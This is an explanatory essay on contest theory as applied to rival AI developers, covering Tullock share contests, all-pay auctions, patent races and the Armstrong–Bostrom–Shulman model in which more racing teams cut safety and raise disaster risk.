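# How the number of rival AI developers changes spending and disaster risk in market-share contests

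## Market shares, single prizes and the trade-off between capability and safety

Contest theory is the part of economics that deals with rivals who spend money or work to win something they cannot all have in full, such as firms that advertise against each other, laboratories in a race for a patent, or parties in an election. One of its standing questions is what happens when another rival joins. For companies that develop advanced AI, that question also involves safety, because their products could do great harm to people who never bought them. The entry of a fourth or fifth developer could change how much each firm spends, how much the firms spend together, and the risk of a disaster. Each firm may spend less while the industry spends more, and the danger to everybody else may grow even if every firm becomes more careful.

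### Contests, effort and equilibrium

In *An Introduction to Contests*, Beviá and Corchón (2024) give much of the credit for the study of contests to a 1967 paper by the economist Gordon Tullock. Tullock argued that the usual estimates of the harm from monopoly left out what firms spend to obtain one, such as money for bribes, lobbying and patent lawsuits (Alexander Graham Bell faced 600 over the telephone). Firms competing for a monopoly could together spend most of the profit it would bring.

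In this literature, a contest is a competition in which rivals spend resources they do not get back, and rewards depend on how much each spent. Economists call these resources "effort". An AI developer's effort would include computing power, salaries and data, and can be expressed as a single sum of money.

A firm can't choose its effort well without some guess about what the others will do, so economists look for an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no firm gains by changing its own choice alone. *The theory of contests* (Corchón, 2007) adopts this concept, which is John Nash's, as the least controversial one for such games. Suppose two firms split a market worth 100 in proportion to what they spend, and each spends 25. Each receives 50 and keeps 25. If one firm alone raised its spending to 30, it would receive 54.5 and keep 24.5. If it cut its spending to 20, it would receive 44.4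 and keep 24.4. Either change leaves it with less, so 25 each is an equilibrium. Both firms would be better off spending 10 each, because they would keep 40, but either could then keep almost 47 by raising its own spending to 22.

### The share formula

Most of the models use one formula, which Tullock proposed in 1980. If firm *i* spends *e*ᵢ and there are *n* firms, then

share of firm *i* = *e*ᵢʳ / (*e*₁ʳ + *e*₂ʳ + … + *e*ₙʳ)

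and the firm's profit is its share times the value of the prize, minus *e*ᵢ. The exponent *r* measures decisiveness, that is, how strongly a small lead in effort or capability moves the share or the chance of winning. The term comes from the study of war: Hirshleifer (2000), in *The Macrotechnology of Conflict*, used "decisiveness parameter" for the number that governs how far superior force turns into superior success.

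Suppose three firms spend 10, 20 and 30. With *r* = 1, their shares are 10/60, 20/60 and 30/60. With *r* = 2, shares are proportional to the square of spending, which is 100, 400 and 900, so the biggest spender's share rises from a half to 900/1,400, or 64%.

| Decisiveness *r* | Firm that spends 10 | Firm that spends 20 | Firm that spends 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 0.5 | 24.1% | 34.1% | 41.8% |
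| 1 | 16.7% | 33.3% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 7.1% | 28.6% | 64.3% |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 1.7% | 98.3% |

These efforts illustrate the formula but are not an equilibrium. With *r* = 1 and a market worth 100, the firm that spends 30 makes a profit of 20, and it would make slightly more by spending 25.

*Contest Functions* (Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2012) reviews a derivation in which a firm's performance is its effort multiplied by a random factor, and the best performance wins. If that factor follows one particular distribution, the chances of winning match the share formula exactly. Luck then matters more the lower *r* is: a firm can outspend its rivals and still lose when *r* is low, but luck hardly matters when *r* is high. The exponent also determines the returns to spending. *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (Hirshleifer, 1989) shows that when *r* is below 1, each further dollar buys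 less market share than the one before. When *r* is above 1, each further dollar at first buys more than the one before; with *r* = 2 and a single rival, this lasts until the firm holds a quarter of the market.

Three properties of the formula affect what it implies about the number of rivals, and all three are open to doubt. The first is that market shares depend only on relative effort. If all three firms double their spending, their shares stay the same, and the extra money is wasted from the firms' point of view. This is less plausible where spending improves the product and attracts new buyers.

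An entrant also takes the same fraction of every incumbent's share. If a fourth firm joins the example and spends 20, then with *r* = 1 it gets a quarter of the market, and the others fall to 12.5%, 25% and 37.5%, each losing a quarter of its previous share. Corchón calls the axiom behind this debatable and gives a counterexample from a sports league, in which the absence of a third team changes the odds between the other two. The axiom could also fail among AI developers, since a newcomer that sold mainly coding tools would presumably take a larger fraction from the leading firm in coding than from a firm whose customers want a chatbot.

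Finally, when shares depend on the ratio of efforts, a firm that spends nothing gets nothing as long as any rival spends something. Hirshleifer objected to this and proposed making shares depend on the difference between efforts, so that even a firm with no effort keeps some share. His alternative better fits AI developers, since one that stopped all research would still have customers for a while. The ratio form is still the usual one, partly because it is easy to work with.

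### One number, three contests

The formula gives each firm a number between 0 and 1, whose meaning depends on how the prize is awarded. In a share contest, each firm receives a part of the prize that grows with its effort relative to the total. In a lottery contest, there is one winner, and a firm's chance of winning equals the share it would get in a share contest. An all-pay auction also has one winner, but the firm with the highest effort is certain to win the whole prize, and every firm pays for its effort, including the losers. A lottery contest becomes an all-pay auction as *r* grows without limit. *Contest Success Functions* (Beviá and Corchón, 2024) draws a similar contrast between contests in which a little extra effort is enough to beat every rival, as in racing, and contests in which everybody gets something.

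In the example, the prize is 100 and *r* = 1. In the share contest, the firm that spends 20 receives 33.3, for a profit of 13.3. In the lottery contest, it has a one-in-three chance of gaining 80 and a two-in-three chance of losing 20, so its average profit is also 13.3. In the all-pay auction, it loses 20 because a rival spent 30.

A risk-neutral firm cares only about its average payoff, so whatever its rivals do, its best effort is the same in the share contest and the lottery contest. The two contests therefore have the same equilibrium. Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2020) derive this result in *Winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests*, using a framework that covers all the formats. A theorist can thus solve one model and apply the answer to both markets and races. The result may not hold for a firm that dislikes risk, because it prefers the sure 13.3 to a gamble with the same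 average. Beviá and Corchón add that the two contests can also differ when they run over several periods and bankruptcy is possible. A firm that had borrowed its 20 could repay the loan out of a third of the market, but in the lottery it would have nothing to repay it with two times out of three.

Writers use "winner-take-all" for both of the single-winner games, which causes confusion. *Tournaments with a Standard* (2024) applies it to the lottery contest. Cason and colleagues use "winner-take-all contest" for the game that the best performer wins outright, and call the other a "winner-take-all lottery". Deng, Gafni and colleagues (2021), in *From Monopoly to Competition*, use the term only for how the prize is split and treat the exponent separately, which is probably the clearest usage.

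In the two-player model of Cason and colleagues, the prize is 100, and luck multiplies each player's effort by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5. If the better performance wins outright, each player's effort costs 50 in equilibrium, and on average the players keep nothing. In both the lottery and the share contest, each player's effort costs about 12, and each keeps 38 on average. So a winner-take-all market makes firms spend more than a shared one if the better performance wins outright, but not, for risk-neutral firms, if the prize is awarded by lottery.

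### Safety as something to spend

In the models described so far, firms risk only money. Models of dangerous technology add a capability–safety trade-off, the assumption that a firm can also get ahead by accepting a higher chance of disaster in return for more capability or speed. A developer that drops three months of testing can release three months earlier, and one that gives its AI agents wider permissions may have a more useful product to sell. The race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, the starting point for much of the later work, rests on this assumption. It need not hold where customers pay for safety. They do so in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026), where firms that use an AI model bear the costs of its ordinary accidents, though catastrophes are outside the analysis.

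A firm deciding whether to trade safety for capability weighs the extra market share, or the better chance of winning the prize, against what it would lose in a disaster. That includes the share itself if the disaster destroys the market or shuts the firm down. The firm's own loss is whatever it would lose beyond the share or prize it would have received, such as damages paid out of its other businesses or, in the worst case, the lives of the people who run it.

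The number of rivals affects the two parts of a firm's loss from a disaster differently. Suppose that equal firms split a market worth 100 and that a disaster would wipe the market out. Each firm would lose 33 if there were three firms, but only 20 if there were five. A firm's own loss does not shrink in this way when a rival enters. Entry also changes how much share a firm can gain by cutting corners on safety, so firms with small shares are not necessarily careless.

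### Three meanings of risk

The claim that competition makes AI more dangerous can refer to three different quantities.

Recklessness is how much safety one firm gives up in equilibrium. It describes the firm's behaviour: the tests it skips, the warnings it overrides.

The risk from one firm's system is the probability that the system causes a disaster. It depends on how reckless the firm is, how dangerous the technology is, and how much anyone knows about controlling it. The same shortened test schedule might mean a risk of one in ten thousand for a weak system and one in twenty for a strong one.

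Aggregate risk, the probability that at least one firm causes a disaster, matters most to the public. If *n* firms each run a risk *p*, and the risks are independent, aggregate risk is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With five firms at 3% each, the probability that all of them avoid disaster is 0.97⁵, or about 86%, so aggregate risk is about 14%. With three firms at 3% each, it is just under 9%.

Each firm's risk and the aggregate risk can move in opposite directions. If the number of firms rises from three to five while each firm's risk falls from 3% to 2%, aggregate risk still rises from 8.7% to 9.6%. Each firm's risk would have to fall to about 1.8% to keep the total unchanged. A model may therefore predict more disasters even if firms become more cautious as their number rises.

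Independence is a strong assumption. If all five firms used the same flawed safety method, and it failed for all of them or none, the total risk would be 3%, the same as for a single firm. If no two disasters could occur together, it would be 15%. The 14% figure is near the top of this range. Real developers hire from the same pool of people and read the same research, so their failures are likely to overlap somewhat, which would make the total risk lower.

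### Shared market or race?

The AI market resembles a share contest in that several developers sell at once. According to Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a market report by a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, 55% of what companies spent on direct access to AI models went to Anthropic, 31% to OpenAI and 9% to Google. Many customers buy from more than one firm. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) uses payment records from the corporate card company Ramp. In October 2026, 44.8% of the businesses in the sample paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 56.8% paid for any AI, so at least 28.6% must have paid both Anthropic and OpenAI.

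These models fit the AI industry only loosely. The ranking of firms depends on the market. OpenAI came first among the platforms that companies mainly use to build AI agents, with 33%, ahead of Google with 24% and Anthropic with 11% (Marshall 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*). The prize also changes, whereas the simplest models treat it as fixed. Menlo Ventures puts company spending on AI at $177 billion, up from $33 billion a year earlier.

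Decisiveness is harder to judge because it can't be inferred from market shares alone. Over the same year, Anthropic's share of spending on model access rose from 40% to 55%, and Google's fell from 21% to 9%. Shares could shift this much because decisiveness is high, so that a modest lead in quality moves a lot of money, or because decisiveness is low but the firms' efforts changed a lot.

In other respects the developers are in a race. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic at the front of an AI "race" and added that the lead could be fleeting. But firms can race for customers and still end up sharing them. In a stricter sense, a race has a single prize that goes to whoever finishes first, as a patent does. AI would have such a prize if the first firm to reach some level of capability could use its system to improve the next one faster than anyone could catch up.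 The same companies may well be in both contests at once, sharing this year's revenue while competing to reach that level first.

If firms are risk-neutral, a share contest and a lottery contest lead to the same spending but different disaster risks. Five firms that share a market run five systems, and at 3% risk per system, as in the example above, the public faces a risk of about 14%. If only the winner of a race runs its system, the risk is 3%.

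## Theory: what each firm and the whole industry spend as rivals enter

Suppose *n* equal, risk-neutral firms compete for a prize worth *V* in a share contest or a lottery contest. A firm gains by raising its effort as long as one more dollar brings in more than a dollar of prize. If the firm spends *e* and holds a share *s*, calculus puts the value of one more dollar at

*rVs*(1 − *s*) / *e*

The factor 1 − *s* appears because a firm can gain only what its rivals hold. In equilibrium the last dollar is worth exactly a dollar, so *e* = *rVs*(1 − *s*). Equal firms have equal shares, which makes *s* equal to 1/*n*, and therefore

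spending per firm = *r*(*n* − 1)*V* / *n*²

spending by the industry = *r*(*n* − 1)*V* / *n*

The table applies these formulas to a prize of 100 with *r* = 1. The last two columns show averages for the all-pay auction, because firms in it vary their effort at random.

| Firms | Share contest: each spends | Share contest: industry spends | All-pay auction: each spends | All-pay auction: industry spends |
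|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 100 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 10 | 100 |

In the share contest, each firm spends less as rivals enter, but the industry spends more. Each firm's motive to spend depends on *s*(1 − *s*), which is largest at a share of one half, so the motive is strongest with two equal firms and weakens as shares shrink. If two firms spend 25 each and a third enters and also spends 25, the last dollar each firm spends brings in only 89 cents, so all three cut back to 22.2. The two incumbents together cut less than 6 while the newcomer adds 22, so total spending rises. Profits fall much faster than spending. Each firm keeps 25 when there are two firms, 4 when there are five and 1 when there are ten.

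A lone firm has the whole market and spends nothing to win it, so the arrival of its first rival raises its spending from 0 to 25. Entry lowers each firm's spending only from the second rival onwards.

Spending is proportional to decisiveness, so at *r* = 0.5 every share-contest figure in the table halves. The formula fails when *r* exceeds *n*/(*n* − 1), because each firm's profit, *V*[*n* − *r*(*n* − 1)]/*n*², is then negative. This limit is 2 for two firms, 1.5 for three, 1.25 for five and 1.11 for ten. It is always above 1, so the formulas hold for any number of firms when *r* is 1 or less. With *r* = 1.5 and four firms, each firm would spend 28.1 under the formula, or 112.5 in total for a prize of 100, and any of them would do better to spend nothing. But if they all spent nothing, any one of them could win everything with a single dollar. So either one firm stays out and the other three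 spend 33.3 each, or the firms randomise. *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes the same pattern: when *r* is above 1 and the firms are identical, an equilibrium in which no firm randomises exists if there are few firms and typically does not if there are many.

They also require that firms choose their spending without seeing what the others have chosen. Hinnosaar (2019), in *Contest Architecture with Public Disclosures*, studied contestants who move in turn and can see some or all of the earlier spending. Three firms that choose at the same time spend a total of 66.7 on a prize of 100. If one firm commits first and the other two see what it spent, the total rises to 75, the same as if a fourth firm had entered and all four chose at the same time. If the three firms move one after another and each sees what the earlier ones spent, the total is about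 79. The leader spends more because this discourages the followers, who cut back by less than the leader adds.

### When the highest effort wins outright

In an all-pay auction, no firm can settle on one definite effort. If its rivals knew that it would spend 40, one of them would spend 41, and the 40 would be wasted. Firms therefore have to be unpredictable. In the symmetric equilibrium, each firm spends no more than *x* with probability *F*(*x*), and a firm that spends *x* wins only if all *n* − 1 rivals spend less, which happens with probability *F*(*x*)ⁿ⁻¹. A firm is willing to randomise only among efforts that give it the same average profit. Spending almost nothing is one of them, and it earns nothing, so the average profit from every other effort must also be zero:

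*V* × *F*(*x*)ⁿ⁻¹ − *x* = 0

If firms make no profit on average, their combined spending must on average equal the prize, whether there are two firms or ten. Deng and colleagues, who credit this result to Baye and others (1996), use it to show why an organiser who wants as much total effort as possible would choose a contest that the top spender is certain to win. They also find that any exponent of 2 or more would work as well. Two firms in a fairly decisive contest therefore already spend the full value of the prize on average, and further entry doesn't raise the total.

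Each firm's effort varies widely around its average. With two firms, every effort from 0 to 100 is equally likely. With five, the average is 20, but half the time a firm spends less than 6.25, and occasionally it spends nearly 100. Entry slightly reduces the highest effort in the industry, which averages 66.7 with two firms, 55.6 with five and 52.6 with ten. This matters to anyone who cares more about the best product than about total industry spending.

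The effect of entry on total spending therefore depends heavily on decisiveness. Going from two firms to ten raises the industry's spending by 40 if *r* = 1, by 20 if *r* = 0.5, and not at all in the all-pay auction.

### Rising costs and changing prizes

So far each unit of effort has cost the same as the one before. A developer that wants many more specialists than the labour market supplies will have to pay more for each of them. Suppose instead that *x* units of effort cost *x*²/2. A firm now raises its effort until the value of one more unit equals *x*, and with equal firms and *r* = 1 this gives

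*x* = √(*V*(*n* − 1)) / *n*

With a prize of 100, each firm's effort falls from 5 with two firms to 4 with five and 3 with ten, while total effort rises from 10 to 20 to 30.

Total spending rises more slowly than total effort as firms enter. For a prize worth 100, the industry spends 25 with two firms, 40 with five and 45 with ten. *Two-Stage Asymmetric Tullock Contests with Cost Shifters and Endogenous Continuation Decision* (Reichel, 2025), which models triathlons, derives the general rule that equal contestants together spend ½(*n* − 1)/*n* of the prize, a share that approaches one half as *n* grows. Going from two firms to ten triples total effort but raises its cost by only 80%, because each unit of effort costs less when firms work at a more moderate pace.

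A firm that pays *m* gets effort proportional to √*m*, so its share as a function of spending follows the original formula with *r* = 0.5. Total spending is therefore 25, 40 and 45, half the figures in the table. Costs that rise with effort in this way make the contest less decisive in money terms, but they don't change the direction of either effect. The size of the effect of entry now depends on whether it is measured in effort or money.

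The assumption that the prize is fixed is less likely to hold. An entrant may bring in customers who would otherwise have bought nothing, and firms will spend more to win a larger market. Two firms each spend a quarter of the prize and three firms each spend two-ninths, so if the third firm enlarges the market by more than 12.5%, each firm spends more than before. The threshold is 18.5% for the fourth firm and about 10% for the tenth. The fivefold growth of company spending on AI far exceeds these thresholds, but they apply only to growth that the entrant itself causes, and most of the growth would presumably have occurred with one fewer developer.

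Entry can also shrink the prize. In oligopoly theory, which covers markets with few sellers, an extra seller usually lowers prices and leaves less profit to share. In the textbook case, firms with equal costs sell an identical product, each chooses how much to produce, and demand falls in a straight line as the price rises. If two firms earn 100 between them, three earn 84, five earn 62.5 and ten earn 37. As a rough check, if firms contest shares of that shrinking profit with *r* = 1, the industry spends 50 with two firms, 56 with three, 50 with five and 33 with ten. Spending per firm still falls, from 25 to about 3, but total spending no longer rises with every entrant.

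Research outside contest theory supports the fall in spending per firm. *Innovation and Competitive Pressure* (Vives, 2008) analysed firms that invest to lower their production costs, and found that each firm tends to spend less on this when there are more firms. The result holds for a range of market structures and forms of competition. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert, 2006), a survey, explains the main reason, which is that a firm gains more from a lower unit cost when it sells more units. A saving of one dollar per unit is worth $50 to a firm that sells 50 units, but only $20 if entry cuts its sales to 20.

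Vives also separated the number of firms from how easily customers can switch between them. When products become closer substitutes, each firm spends more on cutting costs, provided that average demand for each product doesn't shrink. Similarly, in the share formula, spending per firm falls with *n* and rises with *r*. "More competition" could mean either change, and they have opposite effects on each firm's spending. If a new AI developer enters with a model that is nearly interchangeable with those of the incumbents, both changes happen at once, and we can't tell from the theory alone which effect is stronger.

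### Entry costs

Until now the number of firms has come from nowhere. In practice a firm enters if it expects to make money, and it may have to pay a fixed cost *F*, such as the price of a first large training run, before it can compete at all. With *r* = 1, each of *n* firms makes *V*/*n*² before that cost, so firms keep entering until *V*/*n*² has fallen to *F*, which gives

*n* ≈ √(*V*/*F*)

With a prize of 100 and an entry cost of 4, five firms enter. Together they spend 80 on the contest and 20 on entry. With an entry cost of 1, ten firms enter, and they spend 90 on the contest and 10 on entry. A lower entry cost shifts spending from entry to the contest, but total spending still equals the prize, so the firms as a group make no profit.

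A more decisive market supports fewer firms, because firms spend more of the prize competing for it. At an entry cost of 4, about 13 firms can survive if *r* = 0.5, but only three can if *r* = 1.25.

This also makes it hard to infer the effect of rivalry from data on real industries. Suppose the prize rises from 100 to 400 while the entry cost stays at 4. In the model, each of the original five firms would raise its spending from 16 to 64 if no one else entered, but the larger prize attracts five more firms, and each of the ten then spends 36. An observer who saw only that both the number of firms and spending per firm had risen might wrongly conclude that rivalry makes firms spend more. Gilbert argues more generally that an industry's structure and its research spending are determined together. He cites work by John Sutton which shows that where firms must sink large costs to enter, they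 can earn enough to cover those costs only if the industry is concentrated.

### Unequal firms

Real rivals differ in talent, computing power and cost. Suppose two established firms each pay one dollar per unit of effort and a third firm is considering entry, again with a prize of 100 and *r* = 1. The incumbents' total effort is 50, so the newcomer's first unit of effort would win it about two dollars of the prize. The newcomer stays out if a unit costs it two dollars or more. If a unit costs $1.50, the newcomer enters, wins 14% of the market and spends about 12, and each incumbent cuts its spending from 25 to 24.5. A weak entrant therefore raises the industry's total spending but hardly changes what the leaders spend.

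A dominant firm instead spends more when a rival enters. Suppose firm A pays one dollar per unit of effort and firm B pays three. A holds 75% of the market, and each firm spends 18.75. If firm C enters with the same costs as B, A's share falls to 71% and it raises its spending to 20.4, while B cuts back to 12.2. The reason is again *s*(1 − *s*). As a firm's share falls from 75% towards 50%, it moves closer to the point where an extra dollar matters most. Jensen (2015), in *Existence, Uniqueness, and Comparative Statics in Contests*, proves for a broad class of contests, including the share contest with *r* up to 1, that entry raises total effort, a firm with at least half the chance of winning spends more, and every firm with less than half spends less.

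Anthropic, with 55% of company spending on model access, would be among the firms that respond to entry by spending more, but the increase would be small. Between shares of 40% and 60%, *s*(1 − *s*) varies only from 0.24 to 0.25, so a firm with about half the market would barely change its budget if it gained or lost a few percentage points.

When *r* is between 1 and 2 and the firms are unequal, there is no general formula. He and colleagues prove that once more than a small fraction of the firms are in that range, even deciding whether there is an equilibrium in which each firm chooses a definite effort is NP-complete. This means it is as hard as the hardest problems in a large class that includes many scheduling and routing problems. They offer a method for computing approximate equilibria instead.

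One model applies the idea that weak rivals stay out directly to AI. Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, consider teams that race to build the first AI with abilities as general as a person's. They call it an all-pay contest because losers pay too, but the highest spender doesn't win for certain. If team *i* spends *x*ᵢ and its rivals spend *y* in total, its chance of success is

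*a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ / (*b*ᵢ + *x*ᵢ + *y*)

Here *a*ᵢ is the best chance the team's technology allows, and *b*ᵢ is the difficulty of the research, so every team may fail. Each team tries to maximise its chance of winning rather than its profit, as long as it breaks even on average.

Suppose the prize is worth $100, a unit of effort costs $1, and *b* is 10 for both of two teams. Team A's chance of winning could reach at most 80% (*a* = 0.8), and team B's 60% (*a* = 0.6). A team breaks even when total spending reaches 100*a* − *b*, however much of that total is its own. That level is $70 for A and $50 for B. A therefore spends $70, and B stays out because it would lose money on every dollar it spent. Naudé and Dimitri extend this to any number of teams and find that only those tied for the highest break-even level take part. They conclude that the number of contenders is unlikely to be very large, and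 put it at half a dozen or so.

That conclusion is weakly supported. In the model, a harder problem lowers every team's break-even level without changing their ranking, so differences between teams reduce the number of competitors, not the difficulty of AI. The evidence cited for a small field, the dominance of Amazon, IBM and Google in American patent applications for machine learning, is also dated. Of the three, only Google is among the leaders in Menlo Ventures' market figures.

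The result also depends on what the leading team wants. If A maximises its profit while B still maximises its chance of winning, A spends only 15, which leaves room for B to spend 35. The number of active teams rises from one to two, but total spending falls from 70 to 50, and the chance that somebody succeeds drops from 70% to 55%. A's decision to spend less causes both B's entry and the fall in total spending. By contrast, Naudé and Dimitri show that a prize for partial success makes teams invest more, because even a failed attempt at the main goal may earn something.

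### Patent races

A patent, unlike a market share, lets the winner keep everyone else out. According to Gilbert, firms in more competitive markets generally have a stronger incentive to innovate when rights are exclusive and a weaker one when they are not. Kenneth Arrow gave one reason for the exclusive case in 1962. A monopolist that earns 60 from an old technology and would earn 100 from a new one gains only 40 by inventing it. A firm that earns nothing in a competitive market gains the full 100 if the invention makes the old technology obsolete.

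Arrow's argument compares what the invention is worth to different firms, and leaves out the race to get there first. Two papers from 1979 and 1980 model that race with nearly the same equations and reach opposite conclusions about the spending of each firm. In Loury (1979), *Market Structure And Innovation*, each firm pays an amount *x* at the start, which buys it a success rate *h*(*x*), the chance per unit of time that it makes the discovery if nobody has yet. The first to succeed wins the prize. Let *a* be the combined success rate of the rivals and *d* the discount rate, which measures how much less a later prize is worth. The firm's average profit is then

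*Vh* / (*a* + *h* + *d*) − *x*

Loury finds that when two or more firms are competing, each invests less if another joins. The discovery still comes sooner, because the new firm raises the combined success rate by more than the other firms' investment cuts lower it.

Lee and Wilde (1980), in a reply also called *Market Structure And Innovation*, changed the way firms pay. Besides any fixed cost at the start, a firm in their model pays *x* in every period until somebody wins, and then everyone stops. Leaving the fixed cost aside, the average profit becomes

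(*Vh* − *x*) / (*a* + *h* + *d*)

With that change, each firm spends at a higher rate when rivals enter.

The table shows one example, in which the success rate is √*x*, the prize is 10 and the discount rate is 1 per period (about 10% a year if a period is a decade). The last column gives the average present value of a firm's total spending over the running-cost race.

| Firms | Up-front race: each firm pays | Running-cost race: each firm pays per period | Running-cost race: each firm's average total bill |
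|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 5.4 | 1.62 |
| 2 | 1.12 | 12.9 | 1.58 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 20.0 | 0.86 |

When firms pay up front, the same reasoning applies as in the share contest, with a firm's chance of winning in place of its share. An extra dollar is worth most when that chance is about one half. With five firms, each has about a 16% chance, so an extra dollar gains a firm little, and the firm has paid it in full even if a rival wins the next day.

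When firms pay as they go, a firm that wins gets the prize but gives up the profit it expected from staying in the race, so winning is worth the prize minus that expected profit. In the example, a lone firm expects to make 5.4 by staying in, so winning now gains it only 4.6, and if it fails this period, it can try again in the next. With five firms, the expected profit from staying in is only 1.1, so winning is worth 8.9. A firm that fails now will probably lose, so it has good reason to hurry. It also doesn't risk paying for years after a rival has won, because its payments stop at that point.

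The two papers therefore differ on how fast firms spend, and much less on how much they spend in total. In the example, going from one firm to five nearly quadruples the rate of spending, but the race ends almost ten times sooner, and each firm's average total spending falls by about half. The industry's total rises in both versions, from 1.25 to 3.4 when firms pay up front and from 1.6 to 4.3 when they pay as they go.

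The first rival's effect also depends on the size of the prize. If the prize is 100 instead of 10, the first rival raises each firm's spending in both versions, as it does in the share contest. A firm that pays up front spends 9.3 alone, 12.3 against one rival and 7.6 against four. A firm with running costs spends an average of 8.1 alone, 16.6 against one rival and 8.9 against four.

AI developers have both kinds of cost. A firm that builds a data centre commits most of the money before it knows how the race will go, while a firm that rents computing power by the month could stop if a rival won. The assumption that losers stop suits a patent race, because the winner's patent makes further work on the same invention pointless, but it is doubtful for AI. A developer that came second to some level of capability would probably carry on, since it would still have products to sell, and its costs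 would then be closer to those in Loury's model.

Lee and Wilde did not overturn two of Loury's other conclusions. For a given number of firms, each invests more than would be best for society, even if society gains no more from the invention than the winner does, because no firm counts how much its own effort reduces its rivals' chances. In the up-front example with two firms, they would maximize their combined profit by paying about 0.60 each, roughly half the 1.12 they actually pay. Free entry also brings in too many firms when research has increasing returns at first, as it would if a small laboratory could achieve very little.

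### When a race and a share contest are the same game

The up-front race and the share contest can be strategically equivalent, in which case a result about one carries over to the other. He and colleagues credit Baye and Hoppe (2003) with identifying the conditions under which several innovation tournaments and patent races are strategically equivalent to Tullock's contest.

The simplest case is a tournament in which firms pay for independent experiments and the best result wins. If all experiments are equally promising, each is equally likely to turn out best. A firm that runs 20 of 60 experiments has a one-in-three chance of winning, the same as in the share formula with *r* = 1.

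Jensen writes a firm's chance of winning as *h*ᵢ / (*R* + total *h*), where *R* is zero in Tullock's contest and above zero in Loury's patent race. *R* acts like an extra contestant that nobody controls, which Jensen compares to the house in gambling. In Loury's race it comes from discounting, because a prize that arrives late is worth less to everybody. When firms are very patient, or the discovery is likely to come soon, *R* has little effect and the two games are nearly the same. Otherwise, entry brings the discovery forward and so raises the present value of the prize, which doesn't happen in a contest with a fixed prize. Lee and Wilde's race doesn't fit the formula, because what a firm pays there depends on how soon its rivals succeed.

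The equivalence also requires that a firm's past work gives it no lead. This holds in the races of Loury and of Lee and Wilde, where the chance of success depends only on the current choice of *x*. Gilbert reviews models in which experience accumulates. If discovery is certain once a firm's total research passes some threshold, a firm that falls far enough behind has no reason to continue, and entrants that start far behind don't affect the leader's pace. If discovery depends more on luck, a laggard may spend more than the leader to catch up, while the leader relies on what it already knows.

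Even a rival that never enters can change spending. Gilbert describes his work with David Newbery on a monopolist and a challenger who bid for a patent that goes to whoever invests more. Suppose the monopolist earns 100 now, and each firm would earn 30 if the challenger won the patent. The challenger would invest at most 30 to get it, but the monopolist would invest up to 70 to prevent that, so it outbids the challenger and keeps its monopoly. Jennifer Reinganum showed in 1983 that the monopolist instead invests less than the challenger if research is uncertain and the new technology would make the old one obsolete, because the monopolist would partly be replacing its own profits.

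## Theory: the race model in which more teams usually raise the chance of disaster

In the contests described so far, firms decide how much money to put at risk. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), teams racing to build the first powerful AI make no decision about spending and get ahead only by giving up safety. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute issued the paper as a technical report, and *AI & Society* published it in 2016. The model's main result is that extra teams usually make a disaster more likely.

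Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. It chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins by building its AI first. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' systems never run, so the total risk of disaster is the risk from the winner's system.

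The number µ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is 1, a team that drops all its precautions gains as much as the difference in capability between the weakest and strongest possible teams. If µ is 6, it gains a sixth of that difference.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. Here *e* stands for enmity, not effort as in the contest formulas. A rival's success is as bad as a disaster at *e* = 1 and half as good as winning at *e* = 0.5. The model leaves out values above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory.

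### When nobody knows who is ahead

In the simplest version, teams know neither their own capability nor anyone else's. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the situation in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Since the teams are all in the same position, they choose the same *s*, and each has a 1 in *n* chance of winning.

Suppose one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. On average a win is worth *s* and a loss (1 − *e*)*s*, so winning instead of losing gains the team *es*. The benefit of the cut is therefore ε*es*/µ. But the team's system is now more likely to cause a disaster, by ε. This matters only if the team wins, so the cost is ε/*n*. In equilibrium the benefit equals the cost:

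*es*/µ = 1/*n*, and therefore *s* = µ/(*en*)

If µ is at least *en*, every team chooses complete safety. Otherwise, the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(*en*). With *e* = 1 and µ = 1, the chance is 50% with two teams and 80% with five.

The number of teams affects only what a team loses by cutting safety, not how much the cut raises its chance of winning. A team in a five-team race has four rivals it might narrowly overtake, but overtaking one wins the race only if that rival would otherwise have come first, which is true one time in four on average. These effects cancel, so the gain in the chance of winning stays at 1/µ per unit of safety given up.

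Suppose *e* and µ are both 1 and every team starts at a safety level of 0.5. A team that cuts its safety to 0.4 loses a fifth of the value of winning. With two teams, the cut raises its chance of winning from 50% to just under 60%, an increase of slightly less than a fifth, so the team ends up worse off. With five teams, the chance rises from 20% to 30%, an increase of half, so the team ends up better off, and further cuts keep helping until safety has fallen to 0.2.

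In a share contest, where a firm can't recover what it spends whatever the outcome, entry usually makes each firm spend less. In the race, a team bears the consequences of its own recklessness only if it wins, so it has less reason to be careful as more teams enter and its chance of winning falls.

### When teams know more

In the second version, each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. A team with capability *c* then chooses a safety level of *c*/*K*, up to a maximum of 1, where *K* = 1 + *e*(*n* − 1). Weak teams choose less safety because they would otherwise have little chance of winning, while strong teams can be more careful and still compete. With these safety choices, the most capable team always wins.

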